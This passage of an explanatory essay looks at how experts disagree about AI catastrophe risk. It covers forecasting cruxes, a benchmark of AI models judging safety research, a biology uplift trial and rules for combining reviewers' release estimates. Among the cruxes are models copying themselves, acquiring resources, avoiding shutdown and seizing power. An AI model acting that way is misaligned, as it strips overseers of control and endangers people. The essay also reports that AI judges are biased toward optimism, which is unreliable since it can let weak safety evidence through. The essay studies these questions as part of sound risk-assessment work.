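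Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these mostly matched the arguments the other side had listed for itself. But a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had missed their point. Still, 80 hours is far more time than most review committee members will ever spend on their opponents' reasoning.

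### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the best ones, participants forecast how likely the event was and what their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be if it happened.

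A good crux needs both a real chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast. Suppose someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of a particular breakthrough in AI safety that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without the breakthrough, their estimate would have to rise to 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that at least half of the concerned participants had a question about this informative. By their measure, such a question was worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur.

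The same arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because that possibility alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but if it happened would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group thought it much more likely and would have been somewhat reassured if it did not happen. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

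Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment agreed that somebody had solved it in principle, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology able to kill everybody, and whether AI systems would seize power in some small way. The median participant in each group would have kept the same estimate if the US government began to require testing before release, or if economic growth averaged 4% a year.

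Both groups would have learned most from changes of opinion among people like themselves. The top question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. It is reasonable to trust people whose judgement has held up before, but this means a safety researcher's warning may do little to persuade a sceptical executive until somebody the executive already trusts repeats it.

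The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events in 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

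Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to the participants' prior assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. No test result is direct evidence for which starting point is better, though a demonstration can influence someone who distrusts theory. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023.

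The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the study does not measure how divided experts are in general. Its main question also covered the period up to 2100, whereas a laboratory can test some of its disputes within weeks. And people who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. One sceptic said that 1% and 25% chances of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Rabi had made much the same point about Fermi's ten per cent.

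### Who forecast AI progress better

Past accuracy may not show which group to trust. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, as systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

FRI checked the tournament's short-range forecasts that September and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on several benchmarks, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had given 24.6%.

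This is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, and to distrust claims that a dangerous ability is many years off. It is weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, because a person can predict a model's mathematics score perfectly and still be wrong about whether anybody will lose control of it. In 2022 the two groups had often agreed about near-term developments while disagreeing about the end of the century, and in 2023 most questions about AI's abilities were weak cruxes.

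### Judging safety research

Disagreements between specialists can be just as hard to resolve on much smaller questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether AI models could tell good AI-safety research proposals from bad ones. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the models' answers could be compared only with people's opinions.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from one to five and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

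Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% when Baig and colleagues compared each revised judgement with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement was 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, but those cases made up less than a fifth of the total.

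The benchmark included only pairs about which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A limit on how often any one proposal could appear reduced the set further, to 92 pairs. The confident researcher's choice counted as the right answer, and the scores of others who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with it about 77% of the time. That figure applies only to these clearest cases. On an ordinary pair, one researcher's opinion was almost no help in predicting another's.

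In recordings of the discussions, the most common source of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about facts nobody had yet established, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In another 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Simpler problems accounted for about a third: one person had misread the proposal (17%) or did not know about earlier work (9%), or the text confused them both (6%). Researchers can clear up these simpler problems within minutes by talking, but they cannot settle a disagreement that way if it depends on an experiment nobody has run.

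Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 AI models, chose the same proposal as the confident researcher 60% of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, and with so many models, one might reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% when it had longer to reason, and rose similarly in a second version of the test, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the result. The other models did no better than chance. Some changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

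A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search the web. More time might well have helped both sides.

Models may also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on assessing the methods in 1,099 real research proposals and found a persistent bias towards optimism. That bias would be a problem in a model used to judge safety arguments, because the judge needs to notice when a company's evidence is too weak to support a release.

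For now, an AI judge seems more useful for finding an overlooked paper or a mistake in a calculation than for deciding who is right. Anyone who asks for a verdict should at least present the two sides in both orders and ignore the verdict if it changes.

Human experts' judgements should also be treated with caution. Choosing a research project is a different task from judging a model's dangers, but both can depend on guesses about systems that do not exist yet. Asking one respected expert will formally settle a dispute, though another expert might have settled it the other way. This matters for Anthropic, whose assessments of automated research rely increasingly on subjective judgement. A company could learn how stable such a judgement is by having several people make it separately before they discuss it, and by keeping their first answers. Agreement among them would still not prove them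 right, just as physicists in 1939 mostly agreed that an atomic bomb was far away.

### Putting the question to a trial

An experiment can settle some disputes without a judge. By 2025, language models were scoring well on written tests of laboratory biology. Some people thought this meant a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, while others thought laboratory work depended on skills no chatbot could teach.

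In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks were harmless in themselves but together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. They chose their main measure in advance, so neither side of the argument could pick a more convenient one afterwards.

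The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks: 5.2% did with AI and 6.6% without, about nine people in all. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

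This result counts against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn beginners into competent virologists. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate from AI.

The trial also cannot settle the question for later models. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the companies had released better systems by the time the results appeared. Newer models may explain a failed step more clearly or detect a mistake in a photograph, and users also get better at asking for help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that model highly capable across its biology benchmarks. But people already disagreed about what high benchmark scores imply, and the trial had shown that they can be a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab. Only another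 trial would show whether this is still true with newer models.

A company deciding about a release next month cannot wait for a trial. It could instead run the same trial regularly, with the same tasks and a comparison group each time. The results would always be somewhat out of date, but they would show whether the effect was growing.

### Combining five opinions

When no experiment is available in time, somebody has to turn several opinions into one decision. Suppose a company has said it will not release a model if the chance that the release will cause serious harm is above 5%, and five reviewers estimate that chance at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%.

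| Rule | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.6% | Block |
| Median | 2% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | Release |
| Any reviewer can veto | None, but two reviewers are above 5% | Block |

Everyone's opinion is the same in every row. The company should choose the rule before it sees the five numbers, because choosing it afterward amounts to deciding about the release.

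Using the mean gives weight to the high estimates. If one of the five reviewers is right and the company has no idea which, 8.6% is the correct probability. But one person can decide the outcome. Without the reviewer who said 30%, the mean would be 3.3% and the company would release the model. A reviewer who wanted to stop the release could exaggerate, and the others could do little to offset it, because no estimate can go below zero. If the three reviewers with the lowest estimates all changed them to 0%, the mean would still be 8%.

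The median is much harder to manipulate. If the most worried reviewer said 99% instead of 30%, the median would stay at 2%. With an odd number of reviewers, it gives the same decision as a majority vote on whether the risk exceeds the limit. It is sensible if the extreme answers are probably mistakes. But the reviewer at 30% may be the only one who understands a particular danger, and the median gives that answer no more weight than a mistaken one. The influenza board's 12 to 6 vote had the same weakness.

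The third rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying the five reviewers' odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.025, which converts back to a probability of 2.4%. Changing one reviewer's answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers this result noticeably but barely changes the mean. If a test result doubles every reviewer's odds, the combined odds double too, so the company gets the same result whether it combines the answers before or after the update.

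The geometric mean of odds is too sensitive to very low estimates. If the least worried reviewer said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the combined estimate would fall from 2.4% to 0.6%, and an answer of zero would make it zero whatever the others said. Such overconfident answers do occur; one of FRI's sceptics began with an estimate of 0.0000001%. The two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%, so the choice between these rules can affect the combined estimate more than anything the participants learned in eight weeks.

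A veto makes sense when a mistaken release would be far worse than a mistaken delay, and when a single reviewer may have noticed something that the rest missed. But like a rule that every group must consent to publication, it also blocks many safe models, and each extra reviewer adds another chance of a mistaken objection. A company that finds this too restrictive can appoint reviewers who seldom object. None of FRI's sceptics ended with an estimate above 2%, so on a question like theirs, a panel of only such people would never have used a veto that required an estimate above 5%.
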